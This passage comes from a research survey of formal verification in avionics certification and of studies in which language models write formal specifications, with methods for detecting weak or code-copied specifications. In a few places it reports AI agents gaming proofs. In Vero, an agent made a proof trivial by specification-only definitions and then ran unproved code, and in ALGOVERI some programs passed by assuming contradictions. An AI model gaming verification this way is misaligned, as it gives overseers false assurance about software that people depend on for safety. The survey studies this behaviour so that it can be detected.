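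Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, doubts that any reasonable approach could show that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program. He proposes instead to use the integration tests, which the project has to run anyway. Engineers first run them with contracts enabled. If the compiler had mistranslated a procedure, its postcondition would very probably fail during one of these tests. They then rerun the tests with contracts disabled and compare the outputs, to confirm that the contracts did not change how the compiler translated the rest of the code.

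This is weaker evidence than the proof it supports. If a compiler turned `airspeed < 120` into `airspeed <= 120`, only a test at exactly 120 knots could reveal it. If the compiler made the same mistake in the contract, the contract check would pass even in that test, but the test could still fail against the result expected from the high-level requirement. *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon and Ochem, 2025) still calls property preservation an "open topic".

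For some properties, engineers can avoid the compiler question by analysing the object code directly. Airbus does this for a program's maximum running time and maximum stack memory use.

### What Airbus and Dassault replaced

Airbus began moving formal verification from research into its software teams in 2001. For parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M, it replaced unit tests, which check one function at a time, with what it calls unit proof. Because DO-178B treated proof as an alternative method, the company had to agree the approach with the certification authorities.

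In the process Moy and Ledinot describe, an engineer writes each low-level requirement during detailed design as a precondition, a postcondition and a list of intended dataflows. A programmer then writes the function in C. The proof tool extracts the actual dataflows from the code, and an engineer compares them with the design. Next, the tool tries to prove that the function satisfies its postcondition, and an engineer examines the results. The engineer writes the formal specification before the code exists, so this process follows the rule against deriving the standard of correctness from the program.

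People still do much of the checking. The prover confirms that each specification covers all possible inputs, but engineers check by hand whether the specification gives an accurate value for every output under every condition. They also look for unreachable code in a separate manual review. The high-level requirements are still written in ordinary language, and Airbus verifies them with integration tests.

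Even with this extra work, unit proof took less effort than unit testing, mainly because engineers could easily repeat the proofs when the software changed. Moy and Ledinot give no figure for the saving. Ledinot worked for Dassault, Moy for the tool supplier AdaCore, and a co-author for Airbus, so these are the companies' own accounts.

Dassault's figures are more specific but concern a narrower task. Its flight control software for Falcon business jets is C code generated from design models, in units of about 50,000 lines. The models contain a few hundred assertions that should hold even when inputs are abnormal, most of them limits on the range of a value. Testing what happens when an assertion breaks had been expensive and inconclusive, so engineers used to argue by hand that none could break. From 2004, a group at Dassault tried automating the argument. One tool, which calculates the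 range each value can take, proved about 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers dealt with the rest.

The manual work had taken about a person-month for each release. Setting up the automated analysis also took about a person-month, so the first release brought no gain. After that, Dassault saved roughly a person-month per release, until a substantial change to the algorithms required an expert to revise the setup. Dassault had never covered these assertions by testing, so the saving came from replacing human analysis and is poor evidence of what proof would save on low-level tests.

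### NASA's case studies and the SPARK process

DO-333 left developers unsure what an authority would accept, and in 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies a different kind of formal method to a two-channel flight guidance system in each of three studies: theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation (which includes Dassault's range calculations). The studies focus on the evidence each method produces for DO-178C's verification objectives. They are not a complete certification effort, so they don't show what one would cost.

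Projects were slow to adopt DO-333. Moy wrote in February 2017 that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it, and he blamed the lack of agreement on how to apply it. By then, AdaCore had discussed a detailed process for SPARK with the FAA and EASA. The process replaces low-level tests with proofs of contracts and uses SPARK features for much of the work that replaces coverage. Engineers can divide a contract into cases to check completeness and list the inputs each output depends on to check dataflow, but they look for extraneous code by hand.

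AdaCore illustrates the process with an example from DO-333, a routine that checks whether every cell in a zone of memory holds the value FF. The postcondition has two cases. If every cell holds FF, the routine must return "OK" and record that there was no error. If any cell holds another value, it must return "not OK" and record a memory error. The cases include every possible state of the memory and do not overlap, and the prover accepts the program.

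But the record of the failure has five fields, and the postcondition specifies only one. The program uses the other four to store details such as the faulty value it found, and it could store the wrong details and still satisfy the postcondition. A text search would not expose the gap, because both cases mention the record. AdaCore notes that some of the objectives need further verification, and in this example a reviewer would have to notice that the specification omits the four fields.

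Carmakers divide the work similarly under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* sets out a process in which the SPARK prover checks the code against its contracts, while people check every requirement for correctness and completeness. Where engineers switch SPARK off for part of the code, the process relies on an additional peer review and run-time checks.

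## How well do AI systems write the specifications their own code must meet?

In the industrial processes described so far, engineers write the formal specification and tools check the code against it. A language model can now try to turn a requirement in ordinary language into a formal specification, write code to meet it, and add the annotations that the proof needs. The proof checker still cannot verify that the specification is right.

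### Four ways to get a specification wrong

In an invented example, the requirement is that the software shall return the number of a tank that holds the least fuel. If two tanks tie for the least, either answer is correct. A faithful specification has the precondition that there is at least one tank. Its postcondition is that the result r is the number of a tank, and that `fuel[r] ≤ fuel[j]` for every tank j. The table shows four ways to get the postcondition wrong.

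| Mistake | Postcondition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | r is the number of a tank | A program that always returns tank 1 passes |
| Too strong | As in the faithful version, and r is the lowest-numbered of any tied tanks | A correct program that returns another tied tank fails |
| Contradictory | `fuel[r] < fuel[j]` for every tank j | Every program fails, because j can be r itself |
| Misread | `fuel[r] / capacity[r] ≤ fuel[j] / capacity[j]` for every tank j | A program that finds the tank with the lowest percentage passes |

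A postcondition that is too strong or contradictory tends to get noticed, because a proof fails and someone has to find out why. The proof can succeed if the postcondition is too weak or is based on a misreading of the requirement. The misreading is harder to spot than the weak postcondition because it gives an output for every input, so it would pass DO-333's completeness check, and because "least fuel" could reasonably be read either way.

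By contrast, a precondition that is too strong, such as one that rules out ties, makes the proof easier because the program has fewer inputs to handle. If the precondition contradicts itself, no input satisfies it and any program passes.

### Specifications for 500 real software issues

Writing a specification forces a programmer to decide what the code should do, so it might help a model too. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-PROOF* on 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from Python projects. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent, meaning that it could run commands and edit files. Each issue comes with the developers' fix and with tests that the agent cannot see. An issue counted as resolved if the agent's change passed these hidden tests.

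| What the agent had besides the issue and the existing code | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A formal specification that it had to write itself | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover three different proof tools. Writing its own specification did not help the agent, probably because the specification contained only what the agent had already worked out from the issue.

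Ma and colleagues generated the supplied specifications with a model that had access to the developers' fix and the hidden tests. The model also checked whether code could meet a specification and still fail those tests. They screened out specifications that gave away the fix, but part of the ten-point gain probably comes from details in the specifications that the issue left open. About three points may come from knowing where to look, since the location alone raised success to 88.2%.

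The English specification helped at least as much as the formal ones, which suggests that the content of a specification mattered more than its notation. The formal specifications had an advantage in checking the result. When the researchers also required a proof that the agent's change met the supplied specification, success fell by less than one point on average. For the English version, they had a model search for inputs on which the agent's change and the developers' fix behaved differently, and success fell to 80.0%. The two checks are not equivalent, because a change may differ from the developers' fix on inputs that the specification leaves open.

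The same search found differences that the hidden tests missed. Of the 425 changes that passed the tests when the agent had no specification, 134 differed from the developers' fixes.

Ma and colleagues then examined the specifications themselves. The agent received the issue and the code, and wrote a specification and a program that provably met it. Three auditor models then looked for faults in the specification, and between 46.0% and 61.4% of specifications passed, depending on the proof tool.

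The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases on average, was that the specification covered only part of what the issue required. The autopilot specification that mentioned airspeed but left out pitch had the same fault. The specifications were usually right about the functions they described. Only 3.9% accepted a faulty version of a function, and 13.1% were too strong.

A specification can easily omit half of a requirement. In one issue, a plotting library sometimes cut off part of a histogram. The reference specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program that returned an enormous box would pass.

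The agent's specifications failed the audit in 92.3% of the issues it did not resolve and 50.5% of those it did, so it often fixed an issue despite a faulty specification. The difference between the two rates does not show that bad specifications lead to bad fixes, because difficult issues may well cause both.

### Valid specifications that a benchmark rejected

One way to judge a generated specification is to compare it with one an expert wrote. CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming exercises, does this in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checkable proofs. The model writes a specification from the English description alone, then has to prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, meaning that exactly the same programs satisfy both.

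Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *ISOMORPHISM IS NOT ENOUGH*, ran three agents on all the exercises and investigated the rejections.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications that compiled | 161 | 161 | 161 |
| Judged a valid reading of the description | 147 | 136 | 121 |
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 59 | 49 | 34 |

Of Claude's 102 rejected specifications, only 10 contained a mistake by Claude. The reference specification was wrong in 66 cases, both specifications were defensible in 22, and the agent ran out of time in the other 4.

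The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER accepted every finding. In 15 references, the mistake was an "and" that should have been an "if". In the autopilot example, this would turn "if airspeed is below 120, then disconnect" into "airspeed is below 120 and disconnect". No program can satisfy the second version, because it cannot control the airspeed it receives.

Most of the defensible differences concerned inputs that the description does not clearly cover. Suppose an exercise asks for the largest number in a list and does not mention empty lists. One specification may require zero for an empty list, while another allows any result. Both agree with the description, but they are not equivalent.

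Even with more help, the agents still wrote many valid specifications that did not match the reference. Given written guidance, worked examples and test cases, Claude produced 157 valid specifications, but only 56 matched. The researchers then asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 exercises that still had no matching specification. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them, across 11 exercises, matched the reference.

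Deciding what to do with an empty list adds what DO-178C calls a derived requirement, like the rule for invalid altimeter readings. The agents made such decisions inside the specification, where a reader could easily miss them.

The counts of valid specifications are less certain than the faults in the references because each agent judged its own work, although Sosso and colleagues checked Claude's results for obvious errors.

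The audit also shows that a successful proof is weak evidence that the specification is right. Counting one with a faulty helper function, 81 exercises had flawed reference specifications. For 34 of these, Claude still wrote a program and proved that it met the reference. It succeeded more often when the flaw made the reference weaker (13 of 17 cases) than when it did not (21 of 64). Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be uninformative, because two self-contradictory specifications are always equivalent, since no program satisfies either. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

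When CLEVER first tested models on the whole task, the best result was 1 exercise out of 161. Over two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 later wrote a specification that it judged valid, and a program that provably met it, for 151 of the 157 feasible exercises. For exercises of this size, judging the specification has become harder than producing the proof.

### Running a specification on right and wrong answers

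A specification can also be tested like a program if a tool can turn it into code that accepts or rejects a given input and output. This avoids the need for a reference specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests specifications this way for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The specifications are written for Verus, a proof tool for the Rust language.

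A specification passes only if it accepts every valid input and correct output in the tests and rejects every invalid input and wrong output. Problems average about 230 tests each, many of which come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. One of the paper's examples is finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any position where the number occurs is too weak, and one that does not allow the answer "not found" is too strong.

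For 77.8% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three openly available models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Every agent had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, so these scores are not upper limits on what the models could do.

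GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had contained only valid inputs and correct outputs. Almost a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output. The agents may have missed this because the three sample tests they received contained no invalid inputs or wrong outputs.

A model that can solve a problem may still write a wrong specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems it had specified incorrectly. The model was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but failed at least one test.

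Tests like these need specifications that a computer can run, but many natural ones can't run directly, for example because they make a claim about infinitely many numbers. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has the model write two postconditions in Lean, one in the natural form and one that can run. A separate proof can show that the two agree. Tests check the runnable version, and other language models judge whether the natural version captures the problem.

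One of these judges rejects postconditions that merely restate an algorithm for solving the problem. EASA objected to pseudocode requirements for a similar reason.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded at the first attempt on 57.7% of 300 problems. A much smaller model that Wang and colleagues had trained for the task succeeded on 65.7%. The checks are good but miss some errors. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications that had passed and confirmed 90. All the errors were in the part that defines which inputs are valid.

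Proving that the two postconditions agree does not reveal a misreading they share. An expert review of the 300 problems found nine such cases among the reference specifications, which had already passed the tests and the judges. The same weakness arises when one engineer misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and the test.

Examples can prevent some misreadings. On Verina, another set of Lean exercises, adding test cases to the prompt raised the share of specifications that were correct on the first attempt from 42.1% to 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 77.8% to 86.2% for Claude Opus 5. These test cases gave the correct results for each problem, so they were closer to requirements-based tests than to outputs recorded from a program.

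### Proofs of incomplete specifications

A model that writes both the specification and the code can produce a valid proof that the code meets a specification that requires too little. In *SELF-SPEC VERIFIABLE CODE GENERATION*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 400 problems divided equally between C, Java, Rust and Python. Each of four models wrote a specification and then code to meet it, and could not change the specification afterwards.

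For every problem, the researchers had listed the obligations that a specification should contain. An automated solver checked whether each obligation followed from the model's specification. On average, the models proved 71.0% of their programs correct, but only 44.1% of the programs had both a proof and a specification that covered every obligation.

The gap was widest in C, where a specification must also state details such as which memory the function may change. Claude Sonnet 5 proved 73 of its 100 C programs, but only 30 of those had a complete specification. Some of the gap may come from the checker, which gives no credit for specifications in a form it cannot process. The checker can also give too much credit, because a specification that demands more than the requirement may still cover the whole list.

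Letting the models repair their code produced more proved programs, but few more with complete specifications. For DeepSeek V3.2, the number of proved C programs rose from 34 to 60, while the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

Qian and colleagues also had the models list the constraints in a requirement before formalising it. Average coverage of the obligations rose from 71.6% to 77.6%, but the share of proved programs fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, plausibly because a fuller specification leaves more to prove. A developer who compared systems only by the number of successful proofs would therefore tend to favour weaker specifications.

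In Wang and Sun's system (*From Natural Language to Verified C*, 2026), GPT-5.4 reverses the usual order by writing the C code first and then a contract for it in ACSL, a notation for specifying C programs. The contract can refer to variables that the code exposes for this purpose, which makes the proof easier.

If the proof fails, the system must revise the contract and other annotations at least twice before it may change the code. This order is risky because a failed proof may mean that the code is wrong, yet the system first changes the standard the code has to meet. The instructions tell the model to preserve the content of the requirement, and a later check compares the revised contract with the requirement.

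The system proved 298 of 435 programs, but the check rejected 51 of those because the contract did not match the requirement. A language model divides the requirement into clauses and looks for each one in the contract, then fixed rules decide whether the contract passes. The rules accept a contract that captures just one branch of the required behaviour, so the remaining 247 contracts cover some of their requirements but not necessarily all.

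An expert labelled the 298 contracts without seeing the check's results and agreed with 290 of its decisions to accept or reject. In four of the eight disagreements, the check had accepted a contract that contradicted the requirement.

Much of the result depended on detailed instructions about how to write provable code and contracts. When Wang and Sun replaced these with generic instructions, the number of proofs fell to 183, and the check rejected 80 of them. In 51 of those 80, the contract contained only general properties such as memory safety and nothing specific to the task.

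### When the agent chooses the code to suit the proof

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite arrangement, in which people set the specifications and the agent chooses the code. It used parts of 43 real software projects, translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agent either wrote both the code and the proofs or received reference code and wrote only the proofs. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, completed 27 projects with its own code and 25 with the reference code.

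In five cases across three projects, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, but only 201 when they had to use the reference code. The simpler programs were less efficient, but Ye and colleagues checked that they behaved correctly.

The scores for one project, munkres, fit this pattern. The original is a Python library that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Three of the four agents proved all 19 specifications with their own code, but none proved more than 12 with the reference code.

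The usual algorithm for this problem is fast but intricate. A much simpler program could try every possible way of matching workers to jobs and keep the cheapest. It would be easier to prove correct because it checks every possible answer. But 20 workers can be matched to 20 jobs in about 2.4 quintillion ways, which would take 77 years to check at a billion a second. Both programs meet a specification that requires only the cheapest assignment.

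In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found similar substitutions in programs for 77 textbook algorithms. Using the proof language Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash produced programs that passed the verifier for 55.8% of the tasks. The figure fell to 40.3% when programs also had to pass another model's check that they implemented the requested algorithm. Some programs relied on cheats, such as assuming a contradiction. Others were simpler versions of the algorithm, such as a structure for tracking connected groups without the shortcut that keeps later searches fast.

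A postcondition of the kind used in these experiments relates a program's outputs to its inputs but does not limit its running time or memory use. The agents that chose slow code had met the specification, and a more careful specification of the output would not have ruled that code out. In an aircraft, a correct result that arrives too late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Time limits therefore need their own requirements and verification, such as the analysis of maximum running time that Airbus performs on object code.

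While developing Vero, the researchers also found a case in which the proof did not apply to the program that ran. An agent had to write a function that finds the length of the shortest path through a network. It defined the function as whatever number satisfies the specification, which made the proof immediate but gave the computer nothing to run. It then had the computer run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm instead, without proving anything about that algorithm. The outputs matched those of the reference program on 20,440 test networks. A stronger specification would not have prevented this, so the researchers changed the grader to reject the language feature that allows the substitution.

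### What the models could see

The experiments gave the models different information when they wrote the specification.

| Study | Available to the model |
|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The issue and the project's code before the fix |
| Sosso and colleagues | The description, with examples and test cases in later runs |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The problem statement and three sample tests |
| Qian and colleagues | The requirement and the function's name, inputs and output type |
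| Wang and colleagues | The description, input limits and test cases |
| Wang and Sun | The requirement and the finished code |

A direct test of the rule against deriving specifications from code would give one model the same requirements twice, once with the code and once without it. The main comparisons in these six studies vary other things, such as the proof tool, the instructions or the source of the specification.

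Comparing results across these studies cannot fill this gap because the studies used different standards. Wang and Sun accepted contracts that covered one branch of the behaviour, whereas Qian and colleagues required specifications to cover every obligation. The check rejected 17% of Wang and Sun's proved contracts, and about 38% of the proved programs in Qian and colleagues' experiment had incomplete specifications, but this difference does not show that seeing the code helps.

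Huang and colleagues found that incorrect code in the prompt made model-written tests worse, even when the model also had an independent description of the task. Incorrect code might affect model-written specifications in the same way, so that a specification derived from the code could repeat its faults, as tests do.

SWE-Proof suggests that this does not always happen. The agent could read the faulty code, yet the specifications it wrote nearly always rejected that code. But the agent also had an issue reporting a problem, which a developer checking new code does not have.

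These studies also do not show whether models write worse specifications than engineers, because no engineers did the same tasks under the same conditions. The CLEVER audit offers a hint, since people wrote the references and half of them were faulty. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained mistakes in the use of Lean, such as a misplaced "and". Claude made almost no mistakes of that kind, and mostly left out constraints instead.

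## Which checks expose a specification that is too weak or copied from the code?

A formal specification that is too weak allows behaviour the requirement forbids. One copied from the code may allow exactly one output for every input and still be wrong, because it describes what the program does, not what it should do. In *Coverage metrics for formal verification*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2003) asked how much of a system's behaviour its specification covers once the system satisfies it. Many later checks are designed to answer this question, but a copied specification covers all of the system's behaviour, so coverage alone does not expose it.

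### Two specifications for the faulty autopilot

The earlier autopilot program that ignores pitch sets `disconnect` to true if `airspeed < 120` and to false in an `else` branch. The requirement also calls for disconnecting when pitch exceeds 25 degrees.

The table shows three specifications that an engineer or a language model might write for it.

| Specification | Postcondition | Faulty code | Correct code |
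|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | `disconnect` is true exactly when `airspeed < 120` or `pitch > 25` | Fails | Passes |
| Weak | If `airspeed < 120`, then `disconnect` is true | Passes | Passes |
| Copied | `disconnect` is true exactly when `airspeed < 120` | Passes | Fails |

The weak specification does not harm a correct program. The copied one is like a misguided test, because the proof succeeds while the fault is present and fails once somebody adds the pitch condition.

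### Changing the code

Mutation testing is usually used to evaluate tests, but it can also evaluate a specification. A tool makes one small change to a program that has passed verification, leaves the specification unchanged, and runs the prover again. If the proof fails, the specification has detected the change. If the proof succeeds, either the specification allows both behaviours or the change did not affect the program's behaviour (an "equivalent mutant").

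Here are six changes to the faulty autopilot code.

| Changed code | Effect | Weak specification | Copied specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| `airspeed <= 120` | Also disconnects at exactly 120 | Accepts | Rejects |
| `airspeed < 130` | Also disconnects between 120 and 130 | Accepts | Rejects |
| `airspeed < 110` | Stays connected between 110 and 120 | Rejects | Rejects |
| `disconnect := true` throughout | Always disconnects | Accepts | Rejects |
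| `disconnect := false` throughout | Never disconnects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `not (airspeed >= 120)` | None | Accepts | Accepts |

Five of these mutants change what the program does. The weak specification accepts three of them, so the check exposes it. The copied specification rejects all five and gets a perfect score. It would also reject a mutant that added `or pitch > 25`, and the tool would count that rejection as a success even though the mutant is the correct program.

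Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied the method to 794 programs in the proof language Dafny. Their tool made 118,458 mutants, and on average a program's specification rejected 82% of its mutants. Of the 30,459 survivors, 11,035 were in methods that had a postcondition. The researchers read 284 of these, from 24 files, and found that 157 were equivalent mutants and 77 pointed to real weaknesses. They could not classify the other 50.

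The 77 mutants exposed only five weak specifications. One was for a method that should return the elements two lists have in common. Its postcondition required every returned element to be in both lists, but did not require the method to return every common element. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass.

The reading took one person eight hours. At that pace, reading the 11,035 survivors would take about 310 hours, mostly spent on mutants that reveal nothing. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to use the tool on each new component as they write it, which would keep the number of survivors manageable.

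Weak specifications also occur in serious verified systems. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. The program carried out each request exactly once, but the specification did not require this. When the study's researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the program still passed verification.

Strengthening a weak specification after a mutant survives can turn it into a copy of the code. The mutant that always disconnects shows that the weak autopilot specification does not cover speeds of 120 knots or more. If an engineer looks at the code to see what happens at those speeds, they will add "otherwise `disconnect` is false", which produces the copied specification with a perfect mutation score. If they go back to the requirement instead, they will find the pitch condition. Engineers face the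 same choice between the code and the requirement when they fill a coverage gap in testing.

Some tools strengthen the specification automatically. IronSpec, which Amaral and colleagues describe, then checks whether the program still satisfies it. If so, the original specification required less than the program does. For the autopilot, such a tool might replace "if" with "exactly when". The faulty code would still pass, which correctly shows that the original was weak, but the stronger version is the one copied from the code.

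### Asking whether two outputs are allowed

Mutation can only find a weakness if one of the mutants happens to exploit it. A uniqueness check covers every possible program at once. Write P(x) for the precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) for the postcondition relating x to an output y. The specification fixes the output if

P(x) and Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) together imply y₁ = y₂

for every x, y₁ and y₂. In the weak autopilot specification, both true and false satisfy the postcondition at 200 knots, so the check fails. In the copied specification, y₁ and y₂ must both equal the answer to "is airspeed below 120?", so they are the same and the check succeeds.

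To check that a postcondition allows only one result for each input, Silva, Amaral and colleagues have Dafny verify a small extra program that calls the method twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny verifies each call using the method's contract and ignores its body. It can assume only that both results satisfy the postcondition, so it can prove the assertion only if the postcondition rules out different results for the same input.

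A failed proof does not show that the specification is weak, because the prover may just need help with the proof. DafnyCert therefore looks for direct evidence: a mutant that satisfies the same specification and an input on which its output differs from the original's. One method in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, but a mutant that always returns 0 also passes verification.

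The study covered 3,910 methods from two public collections. The tool settled 3,570 of them automatically, and the researchers completed the rest. In total, 587 specifications determined a single output and 3,323 did not. The existing labels were unreliable. In one collection, a language model had written specifications that were supposed to be strong, but 252 of the 359 in single-method files were weak. Human annotators had labelled the other collection more accurately, but 19 of the 185 specifications they called strong also allowed more than one output.

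The whole analysis took 58 hours of processing time. Proving a specification strong took a median of 2.6 seconds per method, and demonstrating a weakness took 35 seconds, mostly because each mutant needs its own verification run. The crudest mutation, which replaces the whole method body with default outputs, was by far the most efficient. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, it exposed 69% using 0.6% of the mutants that the full set of mutations would have produced.

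For methods that DafnyCert could not settle, the researchers tried using the mutation score instead, but it worked badly. Of the 72 such specifications that did determine the output, 61 scored below 100% because equivalent mutants survived. A score below 100% is therefore a reason to inspect the surviving mutants, but it does not prove that the specification is too weak.

A faithful specification can fail the uniqueness check, as would the earlier one that accepts either of two tied fuel tanks. The check tests faithfulness only where the requirement itself allows only one output.

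DafnyCert can also pass a specification that has the wrong meaning. Annotators had marked one method's specification in the human-labelled collection as weak, but DafnyCert proved that it allowed only one output. After reading the task description, the researchers found that both judgements were right in a sense, because the specification did allow only one output, but it wasn't the one the task asked for.

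### Preconditions that can never hold

Suppose an engineer wants to restrict the autopilot's airspeed to between 0 and 500 knots but swaps the limits, so that the precondition requires an airspeed of at least 500 and at most 0. No input satisfies this, so even a program that never disconnects the autopilot would pass, by what logicians call a vacuous proof.

The uniqueness check would still pass if the assumptions contradicted each other, because there would be no valid input that could have two outputs. Silva, Amaral and colleagues therefore also ask Dafny to prove "false" under the same assumptions, which is possible only if they contradict each other. A failed proof doesn't rule out a contradiction, because the prover may have missed it. Finding one concrete input that satisfies the precondition does rule it out.

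Mutation would also give a strong hint, because when no input is valid, every mutant survives.

Contradictions can occur in less obvious places than a precondition. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives the example of a search function that is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions. If a caller passes two neighbouring positions, no such position exists, so the function cannot meet its specification. From this contradiction, Dafny proves that an element of the list 42, 43 is equal to 45, and by default it gives no warning.

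Several proof tools can look for such contradictions by trying to prove "false" at many points in a program, a method called smoke testing. On a private project at Amazon, where Tomb and Joshi work, smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings, too many to sort through. Neither of the two autopilot specifications contains a contradiction, so both would pass.

### What the proof used

Proof-based coverage records which program statements and specification clauses a successful proof needed, which is rarely all of them. The tool labels each statement and clause, and when the proof succeeds, the solver returns a set of labels that was sufficient. Anything outside that set could change without breaking the proof.

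The meaning of a gap depends on where it is. A line of code that the proof doesn't use is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification. An unused precondition is unnecessary for the proof, and a postcondition that the prover established without relying on the code may hold vacuously.

The idea comes from work on models of systems. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) gave an algorithm for finding the parts of a model that a proof depends on. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* (2017) turned this into a coverage measure. Tomb and Joshi adapted the approach to ordinary programs with contracts.

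The proof of the weak autopilot specification needs the first branch of the code, which sets `disconnect` to true below 120 knots. It would hold whatever the `else` branch assigned, so the tool marks that line as uncovered, which reveals the weakness. If the programmer had written the same logic on one line, as `disconnect := airspeed < 120`, the proof would use that line and coverage would be complete, even though the specification would be just as weak. Like MC/DC, the measure depends on how the programmer wrote the code. The proof of the copied specification needs both branches, so its coverage is complete in either version.

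Engineers also need to interpret warnings carefully. One of Tomb and Joshi's examples is a binary search, a fast way of finding a value in a sorted list. It has a precondition that the list is sorted but no postcondition, so Dafny checks only that the program never reads outside the list. The tool reports the precondition as unnecessary because that proof doesn't depend on it. But the search will not work on an unsorted list, so an engineer who deleted the precondition would remove the one correct part of the specification. The specification needs a postcondition, and the tool also indicates this by leaving the return statements uncovered.

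Tomb and Joshi measured how much coverage checking slowed verification on four code bases. Total verification time rose by between 20% and 73%, but a few very hard proofs caused most of the increase, and the median proof took between 4% less and 6% more time. On the project where smoke testing gave 2,897 warnings, coverage gave 78. The most serious mistake they found was a contradiction among the background rules that Dafny itself adds to programs.

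The method finds a larger share of weak specifications in some collections than in others. Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, compared their coverage tool with human judgements of short Dafny programs. The tool flagged 13 of the 34 postconditions that people had judged weak, and no others. In the remaining 21, the proof used every line even though the postcondition left something out. On the larger DafnyCert collection, the tool identified 2,873 of the 3,323 weak specifications and wrongly flagged 167 of the 587 strong ones. The detection rate may be higher there because the weak specifications leave out more, as in the ladder example, where almost none of the code matters to the proof.

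Proof coverage might also help with DO-178C, which gives developers no common measure of coverage for a component that they partly test and partly prove. In *Verification Coverage for Combining Test and Proof*, Le, Correnson and colleagues suggest a measure based on mutation. A part of the program counts as covered to the extent that changing it makes a proof or a test fail.

### Why a copied specification passes

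Mutation, uniqueness and proof coverage all measure a specification's strength, meaning how little freedom it leaves. Pitch is missing from both the faulty code and the copied specification, so a tool that has only those two texts cannot detect the omission. Only a source outside the code can reveal it, such as the requirement, an example worked out from the requirement, or a design document that lists pitch as an input.

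Some methods even favor a specification copied from the code. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a system that recovers a specification in ordinary language from a finished programming session and accepts it if a model can regenerate equivalent code from it. This is a sensible test of completeness, but it would accept "disconnect exactly when airspeed is below 120", which reproduces the faulty autopilot, and reject the faithful specification because the regenerated program would behave differently.

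Coverage can become a target here, as it does in testing. *MicroAssert* (2026) presents a tool that generates formal assertions for processors. After each round of proofs, the tool finds design statements that no proof has used and writes more assertions for them, until coverage stops rising. If one of those statements is faulty, an assertion written to cover it may describe the fault and still raise coverage.

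Copying the code also makes proofs easier, which encourages it in both models and hurried engineers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, asked three language models to write specifications for 500 correct C programs. One program counts the cells in a diamond of size n with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote the same formula as the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. Given the requirement too, which defines each diamond by adding cells to the one before, it wrote a specification in those terms that was closer to the requirement, but the prover could not complete the proof. Across all three models, 341 of 1,500 specifications passed when the models had only the code, and 277 passed when they also had the requirement.

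*WybeCoder* (2026) uses the term "specification leakage" for a specification that contains the implementation, which makes the proof trivial. A specification that resembles the code is worth a closer look, but the resemblance does not prove that it was copied. If the programmer had implemented the autopilot correctly, the faithful postcondition and the code would be almost identical, because the requirement is so simple. A copied specification can also look quite unlike the code, for instance if a model restates it in different terms.

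### Coverage of the requirements

Test coverage can be measured against the requirements themselves. In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing* (2006), Whalen, Rajan and colleagues measured how thoroughly a set of tests exercises formal requirements, without using the code. They worked with a flight guidance system similar to those Rockwell Collins produces and translated its 293 written requirements into logic.

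The flight director displays steering cues to the pilot. One requirement is that if the cues are off, they must appear when the autopilot engages. A test in which the autopilot never engages satisfies this requirement without checking whether the cues appear. A better measure requires a test in which the cues are off and the autopilot engages. Unique first cause coverage, the strictest of the three measures in the study, applies the idea behind MC/DC to the requirement. The tests must show that each condition independently affects whether the requirement holds.

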